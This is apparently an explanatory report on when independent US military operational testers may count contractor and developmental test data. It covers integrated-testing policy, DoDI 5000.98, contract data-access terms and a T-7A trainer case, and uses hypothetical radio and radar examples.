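# Accepting contractor test data in independent weapons evaluation, and what it offers for vetting AI developers' results

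## Background: who tests US weapons, and why the tests were brought together

The US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, buys its weapons from private companies, and the weapons go through several rounds of testing before they are produced in quantity. The company tests its own product while developing it. Engineers from the company or the government check it against the technical specification. Later, military testers who don't answer to the company or the office buying the weapon give it to ordinary troops and judge whether the troops can do their job with it. On many programs, these tests ran one after another, and the testers shared little data.

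Since 2007 the department has pressed its testers to plan tests together, so that one test can serve several evaluations. It calls this integrated testing. Integrated testing gives the independent testers more data than they would collect by themselves. But they did not run most of those tests, and the company that ran many of them stands to gain from a good result, so the independent testers have to decide which results to count.

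### Who wants what from a test

The contractor, the company that designs and builds the system, tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix and to show its customer that the product meets the contract. The customer it deals with day to day is the program office, the government office that buys the system and manages the contract. The office's program manager answers for cost, schedule and performance, and wants to learn from a test whether the design is ready for the next decision and what the contractor must repair first.

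The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an operational tester of their own outside the program office. These operational test agencies, as they are officially called, are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an instruction usually cited as DoDI 5000.98, requires them to determine operational effectiveness and operational suitability. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is how well the unit can keep the system going in the field with the maintenance, supplies and training it will really have. The Army's command also runs developmental tests, according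 to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which refers to both the official and the office) oversees the operational tests that the services run. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans beforehand, analyzes the data separately from the service test agency, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major program cannot go beyond low-rate production, its first small batches, until DOT&E has submitted that report. DOT&E therefore judges whether a test was good enough to support a verdict, as well as what the verdict should be. It has far fewer people for this work than it had before May 2025, when cuts began that would take it from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s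 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A different official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, oversees developmental testing.

### One radio, three kinds of test

Suppose the Army wants a new handheld radio. In a contractor test, the manufacturer's engineers mostly want to find out what to change. They measure an early set's transmitting power and battery drain on a bench, then carry it into a field to see how far the signal reaches. When a circuit board fails, they replace it and run the test again.

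A developmental test checks whether the radio meets its technical specification. The radio must reach the required distance at the required data rate, and still do so after a day in a hot chamber and an hour on a vibration table. Engineers hold the conditions steady so that they can trace a failure to its cause. Either the contractor or the government may run a developmental test. Any test that a company runs on its own product is a contractor test, whatever it measures, so the two categories overlap.

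In an operational test, by contrast, an infantry company with ordinary training takes the radios on a mission lasting several days. Hills and other units' transmissions interfere with the signal, and an opposing force tries to jam it. The soldiers change the batteries in the dark, and the unit's own maintainers deal with breakdowns. The radios have to be production-representative, meaning built and configured enough like the fielded version for the results to apply to it. The evaluator judges whether orders got through in time to matter. A radio that met its full specification can still fail this test, for instance because nobody wearing gloves can change the frequency.

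Yet some measurements would come out much the same in either setting. DOT&E's *Integrated Testing*, a guide for people writing test plans, lists communications range and throughput among the things worth measuring in a combined test. If the equipment is production-representative and the conditions suit both purposes, an operational evaluator gains little by paying to measure range again. The case for integrated testing rests on such overlaps.

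Operational testing is independent because the contractor wants the sale and the program manager wants to stay on schedule, so neither is well placed to judge whether the system is good enough for troops. *Erasing the Line with Title 10* (Wilson, Mosser-Kerner and Wissink, 2010) summarizes federal law, in Title 10 of the US Code, as barring the contractor from conducting the operational test, setting its criteria or evaluating its results. Under paragraph 3.3.c of DoDI 5000.98, the contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that the Defense Department plans for them to operate, maintain or otherwise support the deployed system.

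A company technician who will repair the radios at a base overseas may therefore repair them during the test, but a design engineer who would never be at that base may not stand by to retune them. The rule still allows some help from outside the test. Wilson and colleagues include technical explanations of test incidents, logistic support, training and failure analysis in their list of what a contractor can properly provide.

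### From separate tests to shared ones

Complaints about delay drove the policy. DOT&E's guidance says that "heel-to-toe" testing, in which developmental tests finish before operational ones begin, needlessly held up the fielding of past systems. One reason is that measurements were repeated. Another, probably more expensive, is that problems were discovered late. If operational testers first use a radio after its design is settled, they may be the first to notice that soldiers cannot work the menu, and by then a change means new parts, new manuals and more testing. Wilson and colleagues quote a 2008 issue of *Defense AT&L* magazine, which said operational testing should be "a process of confirmation and not one of discovery."

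But the order of the tests explains only part of the delay. GAO reports that programs often blame their slow progress on problems found in testing, when the trouble often starts earlier, with optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform. Combining tests reveals problems sooner but doesn't make the original plan realistic.

Combined testing predates 2007, when the Pentagon made it policy for every service. Wilson and colleagues date combined contractor, developmental and operational activities to the 1970s. A 2003 Army pamphlet described a single event, held under operational conditions, that would produce data on both developmental and operational questions. The Navy's 2005 framework combined the test requirements of all three groups but left each group to do its own analysis and reporting.

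In a memo of 22 December 2007, Charles McQueary, then DOT&E, and John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, directed that evaluations take into account "all available and relevant data and information from contractor and government sources." The wording is broad, but it covers only "relevant" data, so an evaluator who sets aside a contractor's results as irrelevant still complies with it.

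On 25 April 2008 McQueary and James Finley, a deputy under secretary, jointly defined integrated testing as the "collaborative planning and collaborative execution of test phases and events." Its purpose is to give all stakeholders shared data for their own "independent analysis, evaluation and reporting." Among those stakeholders, they specifically named developmental testers, both contractor and government, and operational testers.

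A month later the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the department independent technical advice, reported on developmental testing. As Wilson and colleagues summarize it, the board's main conclusions were that acquisition reform had gone too far and that the government no longer had the capacity to work its current programs. A department short of people has more reason to use the contractor's data in integrated testing, but fewer staff who can tell whether the data are any good.

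In December 2008 the department put the instruction to use all available and relevant data into DoDI 5000.02, its general rulebook for acquisition. Practice did not change automatically, and more than a year later Wilson and colleagues were still answering basic questions from testers, such as whether operational evaluators could use developmental data and whether they remained independent if they did. They answered that the law posed no real barrier and that the obstacles were largely cultural. Two of the three worked for Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which sell weapons to the department, and the third worked for the department itself, so this is the view of people who wanted the policy to succeed.

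They give a concrete case, though without naming the program. The developmental tests had used scripted firings. The operational testers made the procedures more realistic and added operational firings with an element of tactical surprise, and the service test agency could then count the developmental firings toward its own sample. The program used fewer test assets and less time on the range. The operational testers had changed how the developmental test was run before they accepted its data, rather than only receiving the results afterwards.

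The Department of Defense next set out its full policy in *Test and Evaluation* (2020), or DoDI 5000.89, which covered developmental, operational and live fire testing together. (Live fire testing measures how well a system survives being fired at and how much damage its own fire does.) The department kept the 2008 wording almost unchanged but added some controls. The team planning the tests had to document the configuration of the item tested and the actual conditions behind each element of data. For programs under oversight, DOT&E had to give written approval before an operational evaluation could use data collected outside an approved operational test plan.

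On 9 December 2024 the department issued DoDI 5000.98, written by DOT&E, which covers only operational and live fire testing. Its policy is to "maximize the use" of contractor and developmental testing in meeting independent operational objectives. The Director's duties no longer include the line about written approval, and the decision now comes earlier in the process instead of at the end. Before integrated data collection begins, the service test agency must draw up a concept that sets out which contractor and developmental events might serve its purposes and how it will judge the data. For programs under oversight, DOT&E's staff must decide whether to concur.

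### What changed between the two definitions

DoDI 5000.98 also redefines integrated testing as events that let the program manager, the service test agencies and the live fire testers use contractor tests (CT) and developmental tests (DT) to generate the data they need for operational or live fire objectives, "while preserving the primary CT or DT objective of the test."

Under the 2008 definition, all parties plan together, use the same data, and reach their own conclusions. In the 2024 version, data flow only from contractor and developmental tests to the operational evaluation, and the contractor is no longer listed as a user. The 2024 version also adds a rule for conflicts. If the radio company needs a fixed antenna to track down a fault, the operational testers cannot insist on putting the antenna on a moving truck. They can ask for extra runs on the truck once the company has the data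 it needs, or do without them.

The definition also no longer includes the word "independent", but the rest of the instruction still requires independence. The service test agency and DOT&E's staff must each independently analyze the available data, and the independent testers must still run a dedicated operational test for their own evaluation.

The more important difference is in how the data can be used. In 2008 they were to support an evaluation, whereas in 2024 they can meet an operational objective outright. The initial operational test then has to cover only the requirements that integrated tests have not satisfied. Wilson and colleagues record that the Air Force already allowed something similar in 2009, provided its testers could verify that the data were accurate and applicable. The 2024 rules allow it for every service, which makes a mistake more serious, because an evaluator who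 wrongly accepts the contractor's figure for the radio's range may also cancel the measurement that would have exposed the error.

### Which rules apply now

In November 2025 the Department of War announced an overhaul of how it buys weapons. It released a memorandum on turning the defense acquisition system into a "Warfighting Acquisition System," along with its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. One of the strategy's headings is "Reduce Test Oversight." GAO reports that the memorandum calls for an adaptable approach to testing and streamlined test requirements.

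None of this had changed the text of DoDI 5000.98 by early September 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still showed the instruction with its original date and no amendment, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has no later entry for it. The department did amend DoDI 5000.02, the general rulebook, on 8 April 2026.

DoDI 5000.89 also remains on the official list and still governs developmental testing, though officials had drafted a revision of it when GAO reviewed the policies. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* explains that the 2024 instruction replaces it for operational and live fire testing, and that related manuals cover particular subjects such as software and test master plans (the approved documents that set out a program's tests, their purposes and resources). Both definitions of integrated testing are therefore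 in force, the 2008 wording for developmental testing and the 2024 wording for operational testing.

More changes are likely. DOT&E says in its *2025 Annual Report* that it is working with the services to "prioritize integrated testing" under the overhaul, and that it expects new policy and plans. For now, operational evaluators follow DoDI 5000.98 when deciding whether to count a contractor's results.

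## Decide which questions contractor data may answer

An operational evaluator can accept some measures from a contractor's test and reject others. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, the service test agency identifies which measures in contractor and developmental tests could meet its objectives. A measure is anything the evaluation has to establish, from the radio's range to whether orders arrive in time. A week of contractor trials with the radio might produce a useful range figure, because range depends mostly on the equipment and the terrain. The same trials might produce a useless figure for how quickly operators change frequency, because that depends on who is using the radio and the operators were the engineers who designed the menu.

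In *Integrated Testing*, DOT&E bases a rule on this difference. An evaluator may accept developmental data as they stand only if the equipment is production-representative and the measure is "equally valid under the conditions for developmental and operational testing."

The best candidates, according to DOT&E, are technical measures that need only simple validation. DOT&E reserves the following for dedicated operational tests, shown here with examples from the radio:

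- mission-dependent capabilities, such as whether a patrol can call for artillery in time
- functions tied to the concept of operations (the plan for how forces will use the system), such as passing messages through a neighboring company
- outcomes that depend on the scenario, such as whether a platoon stays in contact when an enemy attacks and jams it at once
- end-to-end effects across several systems, such as whether a sentry's report reaches headquarters and comes back as an order

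DOT&E gives no procedure for judging whether a measure is equally valid, but the test master plan should already contain much of what the evaluator needs. DOT&E (2017), its guidebook for writing these plans, calls for a table of the conditions that may significantly affect operational performance. As the program matures, the table should also give each condition's expected effect, the range of values that matters, and whether testers will vary it, hold it constant or leave it uncontrolled. For each measure, an evaluator can compare the contractor's test conditions with that table. If terrain strongly affects range and the contractor tested only on flat ground, the range figure is not yet equally valid.

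The sorting can change as results come in. In the 2009 memo *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Initiatives*, DOT&E's Director told staff to check whether early tests were realistic enough to identify the factors that matter and screen out those that don't. If early trials show that temperature hardly affects the radio's range, later testers can stop varying the temperature.

### Equipment close enough to the fielded version

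A contractor often takes its first measurements on equipment that will never be fielded. DoDI 5000.98 requires the initial operational test to use hardware built with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes that the contractor intends to use for full-rate production. The hardware must run the intended production software and come with the planned logistics systems, including verified drafts of the maintenance manuals. A software acquisition program must test the hardware and software it will deploy, along with representative network operations and cybersecurity support.

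A hand-soldered radio doesn't meet this standard, even if its circuit design is final, because careful hand assembly may avoid a fault that the production line will introduce. The instruction leaves some latitude, since the company has to follow its full-rate processes only "as closely as possible." If the company later makes a major process change that may affect performance, the testers and DOT&E review whether their plans are still valid.

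Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, one purpose of low-rate production is to supply production-configured or representative articles for operational tests. But a contractor does much of its testing before it has a production line, so many of its early results cannot support the final evaluation directly.

Contractor data can still support earlier decisions. The department lets service test agencies use pre-production systems in an operational assessment, an evaluation that comes before the initial operational test. An even earlier assessment may rely on program documents, simulations and early contractor data. A range figure from a prototype radio might therefore be good enough to justify continuing development but not buying 50,000 sets.

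### Change the test, or accept its data

DOT&E describes two ways to use a developmental test in an operational evaluation. Testers can make the test more operationally realistic before they run it, or the evaluator can accept data from an ordinary developmental test.

DOT&E uses a ship's cargo capacity as its example of data to accept as is. Amphibious and non-combatant ships must usually provide a specified amount of space for cargo or vehicles. That space is the same in a calm harbor and in combat, so DOT&E considers a developmental measurement adequate, and programs often take the figure from Marine Corps certification exercises or Navy inspections. The same reasoning doesn't apply to how fast a crew can load the ship, which depends on the crew, the sea and the time of day.

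Tests of ship defense against missiles need added realism. The Navy has fitted a former destroyer, the Self-Defense Test Ship, with several modern air-defense systems that civilian experts operate by remote control, so testers can fly targets straight at the ship without endangering a crew. DOT&E accepts such a test for operational purposes if the targets are representative of real anti-ship missiles and follow the same flight path. The test gives good evidence of whether the sensors and weapons can stop a missile, but much weaker evidence of whether tired sailors would use them properly, because no sailors are at the consoles.

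*Integrated Test*, a presentation Gilmore (2011) gave as DOT&E's director, describes what the Navy gained by planning these tests together. Each program office had previously tested its own part of the ship's defenses, and no test program measured the whole system's chance of defeating a raid, a battle that lasts about 30 seconds. Coordinating the programs gave the Navy better end-to-end tests and, by its own estimate, saved $240 million of the $1.1 billion it would have spent from 2005 to 2015.

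For some questions, developmental data are the only kind available. Gilmore's example is a chemical agent detector, which testers cannot expose to real agents in an operational test. Developmental testers instead systematically varied the agent, its concentration, the temperature, the water vapor in the air and the detector's operating mode. The operational test could then concentrate on the effects of different services, environments and mission tactics. Neither test fully established whether the detector would protect a unit, but together they covered the main parts of that question.

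Operational tests can also be too short to verify very high reliability requirements. If a system must average 1,000 hours between failures, one set running day and night through a two-week test accumulates only 336 hours, so even a test with no failures would prove little. DOT&E sometimes allows evaluators to add data from operationally realistic integrated tests of the whole system or important subsystems. The test master plan must explain why the data apply and what their limits are. Evaluators can also use results from heat, vibration, rain, ice and sand tests to help assess long-term reliability, if they combine them with historical data and state the caveats. How much weight to give hours from these other tests relative to operational test hours is a statistical question.

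Before deciding which questions contractor data may answer, someone has to choose the right measures. Gilmore describes an armored reconnaissance vehicle, a version of the Stryker with sensors for nuclear, biological and chemical hazards. The Army required the base vehicle to average 1,000 miles between system aborts but set no reliability requirement for the sensors. After the contractor redesigned the vehicle, it averaged 2,000 miles between aborts in an 8,000-mile test in 2009, but the sensors had hardly improved. An evaluator could justifiably have accepted the mileage data and still not known whether the vehicle could perform its reconnaissance mission.

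### Sorting the measures of a ground radar

In a hypothetical case, a crew of soldiers operates a trailer-mounted radar that warns an air-defense battery of approaching aircraft and drones. The radar's manufacturer offers results from its own tests. The evaluator might sort eight measures as follows.

| Measure | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and size when packed for transport | Accept | A production set weighs the same whoever puts it on the scale. |
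| Detection range against a calibrated target in clear air | Accept | The result depends on the antenna, transmitter and software, provided all three are production versions. |
| Time to restart automatically after a power cut | Accept | The radar restarts without the crew's help. |
| Detection range against small drones over hilly ground | Accept if testers add conditions | Hills and trees return false echoes. Testers need similar ground, and drones that fly as low and as fast as the enemy's. |
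| Detection range under jamming | Accept if testers add conditions | The company's jammer may be weaker than the enemy's, or its engineers may know its signal in advance. Testers need a representative jammer and settings that a field crew would use. |
| Operating hours between failures | Accept if testers add conditions | Heat, dust, towing and poor upkeep all cause failures. Soldiers must run and maintain production sets at the pace of a real deployment. |
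| Time for the crew to set up the radar, or pack it and leave | Test anew | The time depends on training, fatigue and darkness, and the company's engineers know the equipment too well. |
| Warning time the battery gets before a raid arrives | Test anew | The time depends on the radar, its operator, the data link, the command post and the officer who decides to fire. |

The detection ranges at the top and middle of the table look like the same measure, and a contractor could easily report them as one. The clear-air figure measures the radar's best performance. If the evaluation needs the range at which a crew would actually see a drone coming over a ridge, it must use the second measurement. An evaluator who writes "detection range" in the plan without stating the conditions lets someone else decide which measurement to use.

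Contractor data still have some use when a measure needs a new test, because a poor result under easy conditions is much stronger evidence than a good one. If the company's best engineers need 40 minutes to set up the radar and the Army requires 20, soldiers will almost certainly fail too, and the Army can send the design back without waiting for a test with soldiers. If the engineers need only 15 minutes, the evaluator has learned little about how long soldiers would take. In *Timely Provision of Test Data* (Gilmore 2010), the Director committed DOT&E's analysts to considering contractor and developmental data whether or not a program had fully integrated its tests.

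### Linking measures to decisions

Evaluators also have to know when they will need each result. DoDI 5000.98 requires the test master plan to include an "integrated decision support key", which matches each program decision to the test data and simulation results that should inform it. The program manager directs work on the key. For each decision, planners identify which contractor, developmental, integrated and independent operational data they need and how much of each, considering what earlier tests have produced and what later tests could add.

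For the radar, one entry might cover the decision to begin low-rate production. The Army is committing to only a few sets at that point, so the weight, the clear-air range and some early drone flights over hills might be enough. The entry for full-rate production would also require reliability and jamming data from production sets, repeat measurements wherever the design had changed, and results from a dedicated test of the crew's set-up time and the battery's warning time.

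The department expects the planners to keep revising the key as the system matures and more data come in. If the jamming flights are delayed until after the low-rate decision, the officials making that decision can use the key to see what evidence they are missing. They can also see whether the program intends to justify a late decision with results from an early prototype.

### Could integrated data replace the dedicated test?

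Suppose the radar's integrated tests already use soldiers, representative threats and production sets, and the service test agency helped design them. Another test may then seem to add cost and delay for little new information. DoDI 5000.98 partly accepts this argument, because it leaves less for the initial operational test to cover when the integrated tests are better.

Many people in the programs would have welcomed a shorter test. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011) reports that by June 2011 the department's acquisition chief had chartered an independent team to assess complaints that testers caused delays and excessive cost.

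For business systems, such as those that handle payments, the department has at times allowed evaluators to do without a dedicated test. DAU's *Test & Evaluation*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, quotes a rule that assessments will primarily use integrated data instead of a dedicated event when a risk analysis supports it. The service test agency rates how likely each capability is to fail and how badly a failure would affect the mission, and chooses among three levels of test:

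- Level I relies mainly on integrated data, with no dedicated event. It suits low-risk changes such as software patches and hardware upgrades.
- Level II adds an independent event in which typical users work in a realistic setting, and the evaluation relies mainly on data from that event. It suits modest, self-contained capabilities.
- Level III requires a full dedicated operational test, and suits significant or new capabilities whose failure could seriously disrupt a mission.

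The riskiest aspect of a capability determines its level, and when in doubt the agency should rate a failure as likely. A change that administrators cannot reverse, such as a one-way conversion of data, needs at least Level II. These rules make sense because an office can usually recover from a bad patch, but an air-defense battery that misses a raid may not get a second attempt.

This exception is narrow because DoDI 5000.98 requires an initial operational test before the full deployment of a business system, and an operational assessment cannot replace that test. Level I therefore seems best suited to changes in a system already in use.

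DOT&E answered the general argument in its memo of 24 November 2009, writing that integrated testing "will never do away with" the dedicated test because someone still has to confirm that a system works in combat. Gilmore repeated the point in 2011 and warned that combining data from different tests may be irresponsible when the way testers ran them, or design changes between them, affected the results. But he did not defend the old sequence of separate tests, and DOT&E wrote in the 2009 memo that unrealistic early tests hid failures until the end of a program.

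Gilmore gives two cases in which operational testing found problems. The Integrated Defensive Electronic Countermeasures program protects aircraft with decoys. Its early testers used special developmental equipment to save money. In the initial operational test, decoys deployed without a command and had trouble separating from the aircraft, which put ground crews in danger. Intermittent failures also led crews to discard decoys too soon. In the Miniature Air Launched Decoy program, early testers had not carried the decoys on long flights. When operational testers did, the decoys failed prematurely after launch.

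Both cases support a dedicated test only indirectly, because a more realistic early test might have found the same faults. Gilmore cites them as a reason to make early tests more realistic. But in each program, the planners of the early tests left out a condition that mattered. An evaluator who relies on integrated data alone has to trust that the planners thought of every condition that matters. In a dedicated test, an ordinary unit uses the system, and will use it in ways that the developmental test plans didn't include.

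That is a good reason to keep a dedicated test for any system whose failure could kill people or lose a battle, but it doesn't justify a long one. If the evaluators have sound data on the radar's weight and clear-air range, they can use their field days to test the radar with its crew, under jamming and against a raid. An absolute rule is harder to defend for a minor software patch, and the department's rules for business systems are not that strict.

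### What the law requires and what it leaves to judgment

DOT&E's memo says the law clearly requires a dedicated test, but Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the main provision on operational testing, doesn't use the word "dedicated." Before full-rate production, the section requires a completed initial operational test and DOT&E's opinion on whether the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. An assessment based exclusively on computer models, simulations or program documents doesn't count as operational testing.

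The law also bars the contractor from conducting the test, so a company's own test cannot count as the operational test the law requires. It is less explicit about a government-run test that developmental and operational testers share. The requirement to hold dedicated events, with trained operators in realistic combat conditions, is in DoDI 5000.98, which the department can amend without Congress.

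The law and the instruction leave the service test agency to judge which measures are equally valid in both settings, how representative a target has to be, and how many days of dedicated testing are enough. DOT&E reviews those judgments on programs under oversight. Two competent evaluators could well disagree about the radar's jamming trials, so the plan should record why each measure was assigned as it was.

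The fiscal 2026 defense act creates an alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reports that certain software programs and fast-moving capabilities may gain access to such pathways but are not guaranteed it. The legislation site Bill Sponsor lists a section on "improving" the requirement in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill.

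## Settle access and test plans before the test

The evaluator can use the manufacturer's tests for six of the eight radar measures, but only if it has the manufacturer's records. Three of the six also require test conditions that the manufacturer may have no reason of its own to include. If its engineers never flew a drone over hills, or flew one without recording the route, no later review can supply the missing data, and the evaluator can only use the figure as it stands or leave it out. Most of the decision to accept contractor data is therefore made before any data exist, when the program office writes the contract and the testers write their plans.

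### Put access in the contract

DoDI 5000.98 applies to the offices, commands and agencies of the Department of Defense, but not to the companies that sell to it. It requires programs to give people with a clearance and a need to know prompt access to test data, including proprietary data. But a program manager can pass on only what the company has supplied, and the company's duty to supply data comes from its contract.

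The Department of Defense therefore wants operational testers involved before the program office signs a contract. They have to start planning alongside the acquisition strategy, the program manager's overall plan for developing and buying the system. The program manager sets up a working group of government testers, users and specialists, and must include it in drafting the request for proposals and the contract. The group defines what access the testers need to the contractor's data, tools, test articles and experts.

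The department has also published a guide to this drafting, *Integrating T&E into DoD Acquisition Contracts*. DOT&E's *Guidance Archive* lists it as a companion to a general test guidebook of August 2022, so a program office should check its wording against the 2024 instruction before copying it. For the hypothetical ground radar, a contract might include terms like these:

- The company delivers the unprocessed recordings from every run of the listed tests, including runs that it stops early or considers invalid.
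- It uses a format that the government can open without the company's own software, and describes each data field and each processing step.
- It gives the service test agency 30 days' notice of each listed test, and reports any change of date, place or configuration at once.
- Government testers may attend, inspect the radar's settings and order extra runs at a price fixed in the contract.
- The service test agency, DOT&E and their analysts may all use the data in their evaluations, even if the company marks the data as proprietary.
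- The company puts the same terms into its contracts with the suppliers of the antenna, the processor and the software.

The first term matters most. A summary might give a radar's average detection range as 40 kilometers. With the recordings, an evaluator can see whether it reached 40 on every flight or 60 on some and 20 on others, and can recalculate the figure using a stricter definition of detection. The second term is slightly stricter than the department's own rule, under which programs must avoid proprietary formats when possible. A program that needs one has to state this in the test master plan and get agreement.

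Fixing the price of extra runs before awarding the contract protects the measures that need added test conditions. Once the company has won the contract, it has little reason to keep the price of flying drones over hills low, and a program manager who is short of money may decide to test only on the flat range.

Nobody can list every useful data set when a contract is signed, Andrew Hunter, a former Air Force acquisition chief, told Breaking Defense (*‘High risk’ sustainment*, 2026). He explained that the subsystems may still be changing and that the data that cause trouble often belong to suppliers. A program office can partly solve this by buying a general right to data from any test that the service test agency later names, along with a procedure for naming more tests.

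### What happened with the T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk is a two-seat jet that Boeing is building to train Air Force pilots. In its December 2025 report, GAO found that the aircraft's acquisition strategy did not describe timely access to Boeing's test data or to its digital model of the aircraft. GAO used the case to illustrate a wider complaint from Air Force developmental testers, who said that programs usually set up the working group too late and that testers depend on acquisition officials to obtain models and data through the contract. Getting them from the contractor sometimes took an extra year of negotiation.

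The other services described similar trouble to GAO. Army testers have to go through the program manager to get data, because they are not always involved early enough to put their needs into the contract. Navy testers said most programs contact them in good time, but others wait while they work through technical problems. Officials on nearly half the programs GAO asked had not consulted testers while developing the acquisition strategy. GAO selected only eight programs for its document review, so the proportion may differ across the department.

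A second dispute over the T-7A concerns maintenance data rather than test data, but it shows how access clauses fail. According to Breaking Defense, an internal Air Force presentation from August 2025 said that Boeing had not passed the contract's technical data requirements on to its suppliers. Rodney Stevens, the Air Force official in charge of training aircraft, conceded that the government could have been more specific in the 2018 contract. An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the program estimated that getting the data from suppliers would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. GAO has reported that officials and contractors elsewhere in the department also read contract terms differently and then dispute what the company must deliver.

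The Air Force chose to cooperate with Boeing instead of going to court. A contract lawyer told Breaking Defense that the government has few good ways to punish a large company that runs many programs no other company can run. The government can therefore get an access clause most easily while several companies are still competing for the contract.

A contract can also leave out test conditions that the operational evaluator will need. The T-7A contract requires flight only up to Mach 0.95, but the aircraft can fly faster than sound. In its yearly summary of the program's tests for fiscal 2024, *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, DOT&E judged student pilots "highly likely" to exceed Mach 1.0 on some training missions. The program office was working with Boeing to add tests at these speeds to the contract. In the fiscal 2025 summary, DOT&E reported that they were still working on it and recommended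 completing the tests before the initial operational test begins.

Better access would not have made all of Boeing's results usable. By the end of fiscal 2024, the company had flown 548.5 hours in two prototypes that it owned and operated, according to DOT&E. DOT&E will not include data from these flights in its final evaluation because the prototypes differ substantially from the five development aircraft the Air Force ordered. The Air Force's own tests in the ordered version totaled 46.9 flight hours by the same date.

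Boeing used the prototype flights to work on safety problems such as the escape system and the flight control software. DOT&E also planned to draw on developmental data in a report on the aircraft's progress before the decision to start production. The reason for leaving the prototype data out of the final evaluation concerns the aircraft and doesn't depend on the results, so testers and a company can settle a question like that before the first flight.

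GAO recommended that the under secretary in charge of acquisition require programs to obtain and use testers' input when they write acquisition strategies. The department agreed, but told GAO that test policy alone lacks the authority to impose such a requirement. DoDI 5000.98 already assigns the same under secretary to issue policy that makes program managers carry out the instruction. GAO also recommended that the department write testers' input into its test and engineering policies, and lists that recommendation as open. For now, operational testers' own policy gives them a role in drafting acquisition strategies, but they depend on acquisition officials to include them.

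### From the test concept to an approved plan

Once the contract provides access, the service test agency has to commit itself to how it will use the data. It does so in the test concept, which is due before integrated data collection starts. The Department of Defense requires the concept to have four parts:

- a design for the initial operational test, which the agency updates at each program decision
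- the specific contractor and developmental events, and the measures within them, that could meet operational objectives
- a formal scoring process, with criteria for deciding whether the data are appropriate and adequate
- an approach to reporting that fits the dates of the program's decisions

For the ground radar, the concept might list the company's clear-air flights in March and its drone flights in May. It would state that the March flights can supply the detection range if the radar has its production antenna, and that the May flights count only if half of them cross hilly ground. The company then knows what conditions its data must meet while it can still change the schedule, and the program manager knows that using a prototype antenna in March would mean paying for another test later.

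The Department of Defense sets no time limit for DOT&E's staff to decide whether they concur. It asks only that the agency deliver the concept early enough to support planning and running the tests. A concept that arrives after the March flights is too late to change how the company runs them, so the program's schedule has to set a specific date.

Other documents need DOT&E's formal approval. For programs on its oversight list, these are the test master plan and the plans for operational and live fire tests. The Department of Defense requires the final version of each at least 30 calendar days before the decision it supports or the start of the test, though the parties can agree on a different schedule. No operational or live fire test may begin until DOT&E has approved its plan, the master plan behind it and the resources as adequate. Thirty days may be enough to review a finished plan,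 but not to book a different test range, so the department tells programs to share drafts with DOT&E's staff early and often.

Each of these test plans must state the test's purpose, schedule, location and resources, what data are required and why, and how the team will collect them. It must also describe the test's limitations and how they are expected to affect the evaluation, which makes the results harder to overstate later. If the planners wrote in May that they could not get a representative jammer, nobody can credibly present the radar's December result as proof that it resists jamming.

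Programs that use the department's faster route for prototypes and quick fielding have less time. DoDI 5000.98 requires them to have a test strategy and relevant test plans to enter that route. If a program is under oversight, DOT&E must approve these documents by the end of the planning phase.

### Which plans DOT&E does not approve

The table shows DOT&E's part in each document for a program on its oversight list, under DoDI 5000.98.

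| Document | Who writes it | DOT&E's part |
|---|---|---|
| Test master plan | The program's test working group | Approves |
| Operational test plan | Service test agency | Approves |
| Live fire test plan | Live fire testers | Approves |
| Test concept | Service test agency and live fire testers | Staff decide whether to concur |
| Plans to validate and accredit simulations | Program office and testers | Reviews |
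| Contractor's own test plan | Contractor | None stated |

The last row holds even when the service test agency intends to use the contractor's data in the operational evaluation. DoDI 5000.98 has no clause under which DOT&E approves a contractor's test plan for that purpose. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy in the master plans of certain major programs, but that strategy covers the whole program and is separate from the detailed procedure for one company test.

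DOT&E's account of the T-7A fits this reading. DOT&E records that it approved the program's master plan in January 2018, eight months before the Air Force awarded Boeing the contract, and that it monitored and periodically observed the developmental tests. It doesn't mention approving Boeing's flight test plans. The account is a summary only a few pages long and could have omitted such an approval, so the T-7A supports this reading but doesn't prove it for every program. Officials on another program could also write such an approval into their own master plan.

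DOT&E can still influence a contractor's test in other ways. The master plan it approves must identify which contractor data will support each decision, and the concept names the events. The Department of Defense also lets a service test agency plan an operational assessment as an integrated test. The agency must write a plan for every operational assessment, and DOT&E approves that plan on programs under oversight. So if the agency uses the company's May drone flights in an assessment, DOT&E approves the plan for the agency's share of the event.

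This arrangement makes sense for most contractor tests. A company may run hundreds of them, and its engineers could not work if they had to wait for a Pentagon office to agree to each one. DOT&E needs control over how evaluators use the data more than control over the test. But its control over use is weaker now that the 2020 rule on written approval is gone. DoDI 5000.98 doesn't specify what happens to the data if a company runs a test before DOT&E's staff have concurred on the concept. The staff can still reject the data in their own analysis, but by then the program may have spent the money for a replacement test.

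### When the plan changes or data go missing

A plan approved in advance would mean little if the test team could change it freely. Under DoDI 5000.98, the team must meet every requirement of an approved plan by the end of the event. Once an operational test has begun, the team must consult the commander of the service test agency before departing from approved elements. For programs under oversight, DOT&E must also concur, and the test lead records and signs the revision.

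Suppose the truck that carries the jammer breaks down during the radar's operational test, and the test lead wants to borrow a weaker jammer. The lead consults the agency's commander, asks DOT&E to agree and signs a record of the change. If the lead cannot reach DOT&E's representatives at the site before the run, the Department of Defense allows the run to go ahead, but the lead must inform DOT&E as soon as possible. This exception avoids the expense of keeping crews, aircraft and the range idle, but it means DOT&E will sometimes learn about a change after the run.

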